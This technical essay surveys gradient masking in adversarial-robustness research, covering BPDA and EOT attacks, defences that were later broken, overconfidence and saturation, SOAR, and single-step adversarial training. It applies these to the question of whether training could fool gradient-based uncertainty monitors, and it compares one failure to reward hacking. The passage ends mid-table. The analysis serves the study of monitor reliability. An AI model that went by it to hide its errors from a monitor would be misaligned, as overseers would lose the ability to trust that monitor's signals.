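Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the network contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The tester runs the network forwards with the real step, but replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding changes a number only slightly, so the tester can treat its output as changing one for one with its input, which restores the gradient $(-0.12, 0.12)$ in the example. The substitute makes each gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.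 Using the substitute on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker, and the attack stopped working against one defence.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly transform the input or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient then varies between runs, so a change to the input that works on one run may fail on the next. Testers handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. Against a defence that randomly dropped activations, averaging ten runs per step was enough for this to work.

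Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in defences that pass an image through a long loop, feeding each round's output into the next. Backpropagation multiplies the rates of change from all the rounds. If each round halves the gradient, 50 rounds shrink it by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and if each round multiplies it by 1.5, they enlarge it by a factor of more than 600 million. The tester can avoid this by changing variables. Suppose the loop $g$ pulls every image towards a set of natural-looking ones. The tester writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and searches over $z$ instead of $x$. Because $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the tester can compute the gradient without backpropagating through the loop.

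### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The designers of eight had argued that their defences would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network; the ninth was a method for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

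| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of colours | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a digit with the closest one a generative network can produce. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy because its search for the closest image is imperfect and accidentally alters adversarial images. The generative network can itself produce adversarial images, so a perfect search would leave them unchanged and the defence would fail every time.

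Thermometer encoding shows how a shattered gradient made a careful test misleading. This defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six levels, 0.1 to 0.6. A value of 0.69 has the same code, so the gradient is zero. The designers knew that ordinary attacks could not work on such codes, so they wrote a special one, but it lowered accuracy only to 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, so that an entry rises steadily once the colour value passes its level. Their attack lowered accuracy to 1% with about half the permitted change and to 0% with all of it, which is no better than without the encoding.

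The designers also trained a version of this network on images altered by their special attack. This is the study's closest case to training against a monitor, because the training rewarded the network for passing one flawed test. Accuracy on that test rose from 50% to 80%, while accuracy against the BPDA attack rose from 0% to 30%. The network's robustness had improved by as much as its score, but the test still overestimated it by 50 points. A network without the encoding, trained on images from an attack with working gradients, reached 47%. Training against the flawed test thus produced less real robustness than training against a sound one, although the flawed test gave the higher score.

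Both defences that did not rely on masking used this second method, adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's robustness below the level its designers had claimed.

When the designers tested random resizing, their strongest attack used a small, fixed set of random patterns. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

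### A defence with convincing gradients

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, seemed to have evidence against masking. It stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them using features from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions while limiting the influence of any single layer. When the defence's designers started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", cat-like features appeared. Gradients that produce recognisable objects are typical of robust networks, and they suggest that an attack can use the gradients effectively.

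*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that two existing tests would have exposed the problem. One is a plot of the loss around an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other in a random direction at right angles. The surface was full of spikes, where attacks that follow the gradient get stuck. It became much smoother when the random choices were fixed or averaged over, so most of the spikes came from randomness in the defence.

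The other test checks the attack instead of the defence. The tester retrains the network's last layer to guarantee that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An adequate attack should succeed every time, but the original evaluation's attack succeeded in only 60% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues then built a stronger attack by combining known techniques. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

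| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard package used originally | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, prepared on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Attack images prepared with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then used on the real defence, removed more than a third of its remaining accuracy on each set. CrossMax had been hiding the direction of the errors without preventing them. The gradients really were recognisable, but that was poor evidence of robustness. This suggests that checking whether gradients look sensible isn't enough to test a gradient monitor.

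An early version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that breaking a defence had come to depend mostly on applying known techniques thoroughly. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether language models could do this unaided. The best group of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of those from real research.

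### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Many recent defences clean an image before classifying it. One kind uses a diffusion model, a generative network that turns noise into pictures step by step. The defence adds noise to the image and then uses the model to remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes will disappear too. The process is long and random, which makes its gradients noisy and slow to compute.

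*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces how accuracy estimates for this approach under attack fell on CIFAR-10. The original designers reported 70.64%. Later researchers, using full gradients with averaging, found 46.84%. A further evaluation, in which the attacker knew the random draws, gave 16.8%. That last figure probably understates the protection in use, because a real attacker would not know the draws, but it shows how much of the protection depended on them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced the test with known draws, concluded that these defences evade effective attack directions and do little to remove the attacker's changes.

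Some of the tests calculated the wrong gradient. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers found incorrect gradients in the software for diffusion defences and released a corrected tool, DiffBreak. When *TARO* (2026) ran a DiffBreak attack against two standard diffusion defences on CIFAR-10, both fell to 0.0%. That attack uses perceptual similarity instead of a fixed limit per pixel, so the result isn't directly comparable with 46.84%.

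A BPDA attack may also fail only because its substitute for the cleaning step is poor. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that treating this step as if it returned its input unchanged works well for blurring and JPEG compression but badly for diffusion models, which noticeably alter even clean images.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Against one defence, which passes images through a learned compressor, the attack using the compressor's true gradients was the weakest of four, leaving accuracy at 78.84%. An attack without access to those gradients reduced accuracy to 48.76%. Accuracy fell to 10.94% when the attack treated the compressor as if it changed nothing, and to 0.98% when the attack used another neural network as the substitute. With compressors that produced more realistic images, accuracy dropped only slightly,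 and the true gradients gave the best or nearly the best attack.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found masking in networks that, unlike all the systems above, had no built-in defence. The networks were trained to classify whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For many images the input gradient was exactly zero, because the network was more confident than 32-bit arithmetic could represent. One filled bubble had a logit of 49.2 for "mark" and $-48.6$ for "no mark", which makes the probability of "no mark" about $3\times10^{-43}$. The computer rounded this to zero, so the gap between the output and the target was also zero. That gap is a factor in the gradient at every layer, so the gradient was zero too. A similar bubble with logits of 18.5 and $-18.1$ still had a usable gradient.

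As a result, one 20-layer network appeared to keep 64% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel without limit. That figure can't be right, because such an attacker could replace a filled bubble with an empty one. Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss based on the difference between the logits, which does not round to zero. Accuracy then fell to 0% when each pixel could change by only 4 of 255 levels.

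Gradients can also mislead a tester who doesn't use backpropagation. Some attackers see only a network's output scores and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that alters the scores so that the estimated direction is consistently wrong. The defence held up against two attacks designed to adapt to it, though that is a small number given how earlier defences fared. An attacker can't average the error away, because averaging removes random error but not a constant bias. The same would be true of a consistent bias in the replies used by monitors such as Gradient Cuff, which estimates a gradient from a model's replies.

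The same mistake has appeared in privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a network's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that researchers developed defences that change the gradients these attacks follow, but kept testing them with attacks that had not been adapted to the defences. Simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

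### Attacks on the uncertainty score itself

An attacker can also target the estimate of uncertainty without changing the answer. This differs from masking because the attacker needs working gradients and uses them to lower that estimate.

Early attacks of this kind aimed to get wrong answers past a detector. One detector ran a network many times with random parts switched off, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout, and rejected images whose predictions varied too much. It caught 96% of adversarial images with 1% false alarms. An attack that also reduced the variation got past it 98% of the time, but needed much larger changes to the images. Another such attack, the one that usually got past the gradient-norm detector, also needed larger changes, with a median size of 0.81 instead of 0.31. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) similarly altered out-of-distribution images to raise the network's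 confidence in them to the level of normal images or higher.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) tried only to make networks look more certain, not to cause errors. They attacked several uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10, including Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, five in this case, and its uncertainty is measured by how much their predictions disagree. The most effective attack pushed every prediction towards the class the model already favoured. It took 150 gradient steps per image and changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels.

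The variance of the ensemble's predictions fell to about $10^{-6}$, and that of dropout to about $10^{-4}$, with no loss of accuracy. Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 normal images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. With large enough changes to those images, the uncertainty estimates caused normal images to be rejected before unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the intended order. Ensembles were the easiest to fool, despite their reputation for reliability.

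These scores aren't gradients, but ensemble variance is closely related to the quantity that Grünefeld and colleagues approximate with a squared gradient norm. If an attacker can push the variance close to zero without adding any knowledge to the model, a perfect approximation of the variance would also fall close to zero.

In the follow-up study, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial training also protects the uncertainty score. They tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

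They had a theoretical reason to expect some protection. With two classes and unlimited data, ordinary training leads a network to report the true probability $z$ of a class. In their model of adversarial training, where the attacker can shift the output by $\beta$, the best response is

$$\alpha = z-\beta(2z-1).$$

If $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network's confidence is 0.74. This is lower than it should be, so an attacker must raise it more to make the network overconfident. The result assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker, which may not happen in practice.

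In practice the attacks weakened the uncertainty scores of most of the networks without making them useless. On six of the CIFAR-10 networks, Ledda and colleagues mixed normal images with images from ten unfamiliar classes and used entropy to tell them apart. Before the attack, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. When they altered the unfamiliar images to make the networks' predictions more certain, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks. For the sixth it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, which means its predictions were usually more certain on the unfamiliar images than on the normal ones. That network had 64% accuracy under ordinary adversarial attack, higher than some networks whose uncertainty scores withstood attack well, so accuracy under attack doesn't guarantee a reliable uncertainty score.

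Masking affected this study too. The attacks changed one network's entropy by only 0.15 on average, less than half the change in the next most stable network. But that network's design is known to obscure gradients, so Ledda and colleagues marked the result as unreliable. An uncertainty score that barely changes under attack may be robust, or the attack may have lacked usable gradients.

### How much carries over to training against a monitor

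A gradient monitor can fail in the same way as these tests. If it treats a small gradient as a sign of confidence, it will classify an answer with a masked gradient as confident.

However, the effect on a monitor depends heavily on which gradient it uses. Thermometer encoding, compression and diffusion cleaning all act on the image before it reaches the classifier, so they obstruct the gradient on its way back to the input but leave the classifier's parameter gradients intact. This is why designers can still train a classifier behind such a step. GradNorm uses the gradient for the last layer's weights, which none of these steps would remove. The ballot classifiers are a more serious problem for monitors that use parameter gradients. Their zero gradient arises at the output, where backpropagation starts, so the gradient of the same loss is also zero for the weights.

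Most of the masking also came from people's design choices, such as adding the encoder or the random resizing, whereas training with a gradient penalty can only adjust the weights of a network whose design is already fixed. The history resembles the selection of finished models, since researchers published defences that had passed the standard attacks, and many of those turned out to have masked gradients. But it doesn't show that gradient descent would find a mask by itself. The ballot classifiers show that ordinary training can produce one, though their training didn't reward small gradients.

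The attacks on uncertainty scores are closer to training against a monitor in one respect, because an optimiser pushed a score towards "confident" while accuracy stayed the same. But the optimiser worked on one image at a time, whereas training would have to find a single set of weights that lowers the score across many inputs, including inputs not used in training, while the task loss penalises any change that produces errors. Training also has more to adjust, with millions or billions of weights, while someone attacking a small photograph can only slightly change its 3,072 values.

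## Can a model quiet its gradients simply by becoming overconfident?

Doubling the cat classifier's weights made it look more certain without changing any of its answers. A larger network can do the same by scaling up all its logits. Once its probabilities are close enough to 0 and 1, its gradients almost vanish. This condition, called saturation, produced the zero gradients in the ballot classifiers. Saturation is probably the easiest way for training to satisfy a monitor that treats small gradients as confidence, because the network doesn't have to learn anything.

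### How far overconfidence can lower the signal

The cat-and-dog classifier is a logistic regression, for which the squared-gradient estimate of Grünefeld and colleagues is

$$\|\nabla_w\, p\|^2 = p^2(1-p)^2\,\|x\|^2.$$

Suppose $\|x\| = 1$ and $p = 0.7$. The signal is then $0.21^2 = 0.0441$. Multiplying all the weights by about 5.4 changes no decisions, but it raises the logit from 0.85 to 4.60 and $p$ from 0.7 to 0.99. The signal falls to $0.0099^2 = 0.000098$, about 450 times smaller. For a monitor that uses the loss on the predicted class, the squared norm falls 900-fold, from $0.3^2$ to $0.01^2$.

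Input gradients shrink less because the weights are a factor in their norm, $p(1-p)\|w\|$. At the input, where a monitor would measure it, this norm falls only to about a quarter of its old value. At the boundary between the classes, where $p = 0.5$, the same change makes the output 5.4 times steeper. The distance from the input to that boundary stays the same.

### What overconfidence costs in training

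The task loss works against this, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the model assigns the same $p$ to a large group of inputs and is right on 70% of them. Its expected cross-entropy is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p),$$

which rises from 0.611 at $p = 0.7$ to 1.389 at $p = 0.99$. Each right answer now costs 0.01 instead of 0.36, but each wrong one costs 4.61 instead of 1.20.

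Now add the gradient signal as a penalty with weight $\lambda$, so that training minimises $L(p) + \lambda\,p^2(1-p)^2$. The loss $L$ has its minimum at $p = 0.7$ and is therefore flat there, while the penalty is still falling. Setting the slope of the sum with respect to the logit to zero gives

$$p - 0.7 = 2\lambda\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, so any positive penalty pushes the best $p$ above the true rate.

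| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Best $p$ | Expected cross-entropy | Gradient signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.0441 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.614 | 0.0378 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.663 | 0.0198 |
| 17.7 | 0.91 | 0.780 | 0.0072 |
| about 1,500 | 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.0001 |

Raising confidence from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the total loss once $\lambda$ passes about 17.7, because the penalty then falls by more than the 0.778 that the task loss rises. At that weight, though, stopping at 0.91 lowers the total further, because most of the signal has already gone by then and the loss on wrong answers keeps rising. The task loss therefore limits overconfidence but can't prevent it.

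This is a derivation for one idealised group of inputs, not an experiment, and the values of $\lambda$ would change with the size of $x$. It also assumes that the model makes mistakes on its training data, but large networks often fit that data almost perfectly. If the model is right every time in training, the expected loss is just $-\ln p$, so raising $p$ lowers both the loss and the penalty. Overconfidence then increases the loss only on new inputs, where the model may still be right just 70% of the time.

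### SOAR, a penalty that weakened as confidence rose

Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with SOAR, a training penalty meant to protect image classifiers without generating full adversarial attacks during training. They approximated the loss on a changed image $x+\delta$ by

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla_x^2\ell(x)\,\delta,$$

where the second term contains the input gradient and the third contains the curvature, the rate at which that gradient itself changes. The penalty is an upper limit on how much an attacker could raise this approximate loss. Computing the full curvature of a large network is too expensive, so they estimated it by comparing the input gradient at two nearby points in a random direction.

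They first worked out what a penalty of this kind does in logistic regression. With $d$ input values and a maximum change of $\varepsilon$ to each, it becomes

$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\;|p-y|\,\|w\| \;+\; \frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2 .$$

Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the weights, which makes the classifier less sensitive to its input, as intended. But if the classifier is right and very confident, $|p-y|$ and $p(1-p)$ are both close to zero, and the penalty nearly disappears even with large weights. Ordinary training already pushes towards confident correct answers. When the classifier is this confident, the curvature at the original image is a poor guide to the loss on a changed image, because the loss is flat near the original and rises steeply farther away.

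The experiments were consistent with this analysis. Ma and colleagues took a small network already trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and continued training it with the penalty. In one version, they computed the penalty at the original training images. They then attacked each network both with PGD on its own gradients and with adversarial images made for a separate, undefended network.

| Training | Average confidence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, direct attack | Accuracy, transferred attack |
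|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.11% | 92.54% | 0.14% | – |
| SOAR at the original images | 99.99% | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| SOAR at slightly attacked images | 97.71% | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |
| Adversarial training | 70.33% | 80.64% | 42.86% | 77.19% |

A transferred attack should be weaker than a direct one, because it exploits another network's weaknesses. Against the first version of SOAR it was far stronger, which shows that adversarial images still existed but the network's own gradients didn't lead the direct attack to them. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 entries in its input gradient were nonzero. After adversarial training, all 3,072 were usable.

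This is close to the definition of hidden uncertainty. Average confidence rose from 98.11% to 99.99% while accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so a monitor that relied on output confidence would have shown an improvement when there was none. Ma and colleagues were studying attacks and did not test such a monitor. Some of the rise in confidence may have come from the extra training rather than the penalty. But SOAR started from a realistic network, and that network could lower the gradients in the penalty by becoming overconfident.

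To remedy this, they calculated the penalty where the network is less confident. Before each update, they shifted the image randomly and then moved it one step in the direction that raises the loss, using up to half of the permitted change. They calculated both the loss and the penalty at the shifted image. Average confidence fell back to 97.71%, and the direct attack became stronger than the transferred one, as it should be. Calculating the loss at the shifted image is a mild form of adversarial training, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

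### The gap that remained after the fix

Ma and colleagues then ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately on the corrected version. Each attack could change every colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels.

| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cross-entropy loss | 53.40% | 41.57% |
| Gradient of a loss based on logit differences | 18.25% | 38.99% |
| Search for the nearest class boundary | 20.22% | 39.68% |
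| Square, which uses output scores but no gradients | 35.94% | 47.84% |

SOAR was ahead on the attack that used the same loss as its penalty and well behind on the other three. Ma and colleagues gave three possible explanations. The network might have adapted specifically to attacks based on cross-entropy, its gradients might still be partly masked, or the approximation might be too inaccurate for changes this large. The first two are hard to tell apart, because saturation would also weaken the cross-entropy attack without weakening the logit-based one.

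They argued that masking could not explain the whole improvement. If a defence only masks its gradients, an attack that doesn't rely on them should be able to reduce accuracy to zero. SOAR kept 35.94% accuracy against Square and 68.57% against SimBA, two attacks that use only output scores.

The argument is partly convincing. An attack can fail for other reasons, and saturation also makes output scores less useful to an attacker. Another test in the same study limited the overall length of the change to the image instead of the change to each value. At the largest limit, SOAR kept 51.37% under the cross-entropy attack but only 0.97% under the logit attack, so almost all of its apparent robustness there was false. The improvement looks real for small changes. When the attacks could change each value by only 4 levels, SOAR kept at least 52% against all four.

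### Overconfidence without a gradient penalty

The fault appeared before SOAR in defensive distillation, a 2015 method that trained a second network on the output probabilities of a first, using a high softmax temperature for both. When the second network was then run at the normal temperature of 1, its logits, which suited the high temperature, were far too large. Its outputs therefore saturated, and attacks that followed the gradient of the loss stalled. Carlini and Wagner later broke the defence with attacks that used the logits.

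Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, explain why changing the temperature adds no protection. They show that no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less can cause an error if

$$\frac{\ell_0-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|}\;\ge\;\varepsilon .$$

As before, $\ell(x)$ is the current loss and $\ell_0$ is the loss at which the answer can become wrong. The new term $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed a straight-line prediction from the gradient. A very high temperature shrinks the gradient but also makes the outputs nearly uniform, which closes the gap between $\ell(x)$ and $\ell_0$. At a very low temperature, the outputs become nearly certain and the loss jumps between inputs, so a gradient near zero predicts it badly.

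In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced the effect without further training. They took trained classifiers that judged whether film reviews were positive and multiplied the logits by a large constant. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, while average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. Under an attack that replaces words, accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35%, but rescaling the logits to give reasonable confidence removed most of this apparent gain.

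Several of the failed attacks used no gradients. They changed the text and observed the predicted probability, which barely moved because it was so close to 1. SimBA also relies on output scores, so its results are weaker evidence that SOAR's robustness was real.

Raina and colleagues found that training could cause the same overconfidence by accident. Some training methods rescale each gradient to a standard size before using it, and adding this step to ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96%. Accuracy under the word-replacement attack rose to 47.22%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed. The step does not reward small gradients, but it probably keeps the updates large even when the loss is tiny, so the logits keep growing.

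### The ballot classifiers at the numerical limit

In the ballot study, saturation reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about $1.2\times10^{-38}$. With two classes, the smaller probability drops below that limit when the logits differ by more than about 87. In the logistic example, reaching that difference would require multiplying the original weights by about 100.

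Mahmood and colleagues measured the input gradient for 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network had classified correctly. The gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 in a 20-layer network trained only on clear-cut bubbles, but never zero in a linear classifier with 2,001 parameters trained on the same images.

The 20-layer network also had zero gradients on images unlike its training data. Of 1,000 correctly classified artificial marks designed to fall near the boundary between filled and empty, 996 gave a gradient of exactly zero. A monitor that used the loss on the predicted class would have given nearly all of them maximum confidence. Yet the network's accuracy was only 79% on a validation set that included artificial marks, compared with almost 100% on clear bubbles. The measurements don't include marks that the network got wrong, so they don't show whether its errors had zero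 gradients too.

Zero gradients were also unrelated to how robust the network was. When every pixel could change by up to 8 levels, the network trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy even under the logit-based attack, so its robustness to small changes was real. When the changes had no limit, its accuracy stayed at 100% under the cross-entropy attack but fell to 0% under the logit-based attack. The network that the logit-based attack had defeated with tiny changes had the same design, but its training included artificial marks, and it had zero gradients on only 179 of the 1,000 bubbles.

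*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) reported masking in classifiers of handwritten digits four years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe it in networks without a defence. The classifiers were trained with a method designed to protect private data rather than to block attacks. It limits the influence of each example by clipping its gradient, then adds random noise. With a lot of noise and a high clipping limit, the success rate of PGD stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even with many more.

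Networks with moderate confidence can also have misleading gradients, so overconfidence is not the only cause of masking. Label smoothing discourages high confidence by lowering the training target for the correct class below 1. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined it with training on single-step attacks that began from large random changes. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to about 75% as they increased the smoothing, but most of that robustness was false. The effect was much smaller when they trained on ten-step attacks.

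### Gradient penalties that made networks smoother

Penalising gradients does not always cause gradient masking. Finlay and Oberman trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a penalty on the squared norm of the input gradient. They estimated the norm from the change in loss over a small, finite step, so the penalty also affected some curvature that the gradient at a single point would miss. They then ran four attacks on each of 1,000 images and counted the most successful attack for each image. One attack used no gradients, and another searched far from the original image.

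With changes of up to 2 levels per colour value, the undefended network was wrong on 70.82% of the images, the penalised network on 18.47%, and a network adversarially trained at that strength on 16.80%. Saturation can't account for most of the penalised network's improvement, because the test included attacks designed to work when gradients fail. The penalty also raised the error on unaltered images from 4.36% to 9.02%. With larger changes of up to 8 levels, the penalised network was wrong on 58.69% of images, compared with 46.02% after adversarial training at that strength.

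Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained similar results on ImageNet with a large modern network. They penalized the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient, calculated only on unaltered images. They tested the network with AutoAttack, which includes Square, at changes of up to 4 levels.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Average gradient norm | Average curvature |
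|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.12% | 0.31 | 0.75 |

The low curvature counts against saturation, because a saturated network should be flat at the image and steep a short distance away. Transferred attacks were also weaker than direct ones, leaving accuracy at 63.59% instead of 54%, whereas they were stronger against SOAR's first version. Even with the penalty, the gradients made the network look slightly more robust than it was. At the original images they were as small, on average, as after adversarial training, but they grew faster as the image moved in the direction of an attack, and accuracy under attack was 4.5 points lower.

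The result depended heavily on the network's activation function, the non-linear step applied between layers. A smaller network trained with the penalty kept 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with a smooth activation function, but only 6.82% with ReLU, which has a sharp corner. Adversarial training gave 31 to 33% with either. The ReLU network failed to learn the task properly, reaching only 16.94% accuracy on unaltered images, rather than becoming overconfident and hiding its weakness.

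One reason these penalties produced real smoothness may be that they used the correct labels. Take the group of inputs on which the model is right 70% of the time, again with $\|x\| = 1$. If the penalty uses the true label, the average squared norm of the parameter gradient is

$$0.7\,(1-p)^2+0.3\,p^2 ,$$

a scoring rule that is lowest when $p$ is 0.7. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases it from 0.210 to 0.294, so this penalty opposes overconfidence. For an input gradient, the opposition is stronger still, because growing weights make the gradient larger. The protection fails when the model makes no mistakes in training, since both terms of the objective then favour $p$ close to 1. That may be what happened to SOAR, which also used true labels but started from an already trained network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used label smoothing and blended images together during training, so their network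 never had targets of exactly 0 and 1 to fit.

Developers lose this protection when they train on a deployed monitor's score, because that score uses no correct labels. The successful input-gradient penalties are therefore weaker evidence about training against a monitor than their robustness scores suggest.

Real smoothness can also make a gradient less useful for finding errors. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared gradient norms on images that each network had misclassified. Nearly all of these norms were large after adversarial training, but many more were small after training with the gradient penalty. Saturation can't explain this, because the researchers calculated the gradient for the correct class. On a misclassified image, that class has a probability of at most one half, which leaves a large gap between output and target. The gradients on those errors were small because the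 network's output had become insensitive to the input.

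## Can training make gradients misleading without making them small?

Saturation is fairly easy to notice because the gradients almost vanish. But a gradient can also keep its size and point in the wrong direction, so that following it no longer leads to the inputs on which the network fails. Single-step adversarial training, a method of making image classifiers robust that requires relatively little computation, has produced such gradients.

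Standard adversarial training uses PGD to search for a damaging version of each training image, often in about ten steps, and every step needs another backward pass through the network. The single-step method makes do with one gradient. Its usual form, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes an image $x$ with label $y$ into

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y)\big).$$

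The attack changes every colour value by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The network then trains on $x_{\text{adv}}$ with the original label. For the next batch of images, the attack uses the updated network's gradient.

The network therefore supplies the gradient that determines how hard its own training examples are. A weight change that turned this gradient in a harmless direction would make the examples easier and lower the training loss without making the network more robust. But no single update is calculated to produce such a change, because each one treats the finished example as fixed. Differentiating through the attack would add almost nothing, since the sign function has a slope of zero everywhere except at zero. The updates therefore contain less information about how to weaken the attack than double backpropagation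 would provide about how to reduce a gradient penalty.

### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argued that for a sufficiently flexible network this objective has at least two very different minima. At the robust minimum, no permitted change $\delta$ causes a high loss:

$$\ell(x_{\text{adv}})\;\approx\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;0 .$$

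At the degenerate minimum, damaging changes still exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them:

$$\ell(x_{\text{adv}})\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta).$$

The training loss is low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues compared the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, because the network meets the formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

A small change to the cat classifier can reverse its input gradient without shrinking it. The original logit is $u = x_1 - x_2$, and the new one is $u - 0.1\sin(20(u-2))$. The sine term changes the logit by at most 0.1, so the two classifiers agree on nearly every picture. At the picture $(3,1)$ the sine term is zero, so the confidence in "cat" is still 0.88. But the term's slope there is $-2$, which changes the logit's slope in $u$ from 1 to $-1$ and the input gradient from $(-0.12, 0.12)$ to $(0.12, -0.12)$.

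With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, FGSM used to produce $(1.5, 2.5)$, which the classifier labels "dog". It now produces $(4.5, -0.5)$, which the classifier labels "cat" with even more confidence, at a logit of about 5. The classifier still mislabels $(1.5, 2.5)$, but the attack no longer finds it. The parameter gradient also reverses and keeps its norm of 0.38, so a monitor that measured the norm of either gradient would detect no change.

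The argument shows that a degenerate minimum can exist, but not that training will reach it. For that, Tramèr and colleagues examined trained networks.

### Measurements on the Inception networks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on ImageNet using a single-step attack. The attack, a variant of FGSM, moved each image towards the class that the network rated least likely, by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The trained network resisted single-step attacks, and the researchers expected it to also resist examples made for other networks.

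Tramèr and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Inception v3. They also ran an iterative attack on 1,000 test images to estimate how far a single step fell short of the worst permitted change. The table gives their results. The error rates are for 10,000 test images, except in the row for no attack.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
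| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
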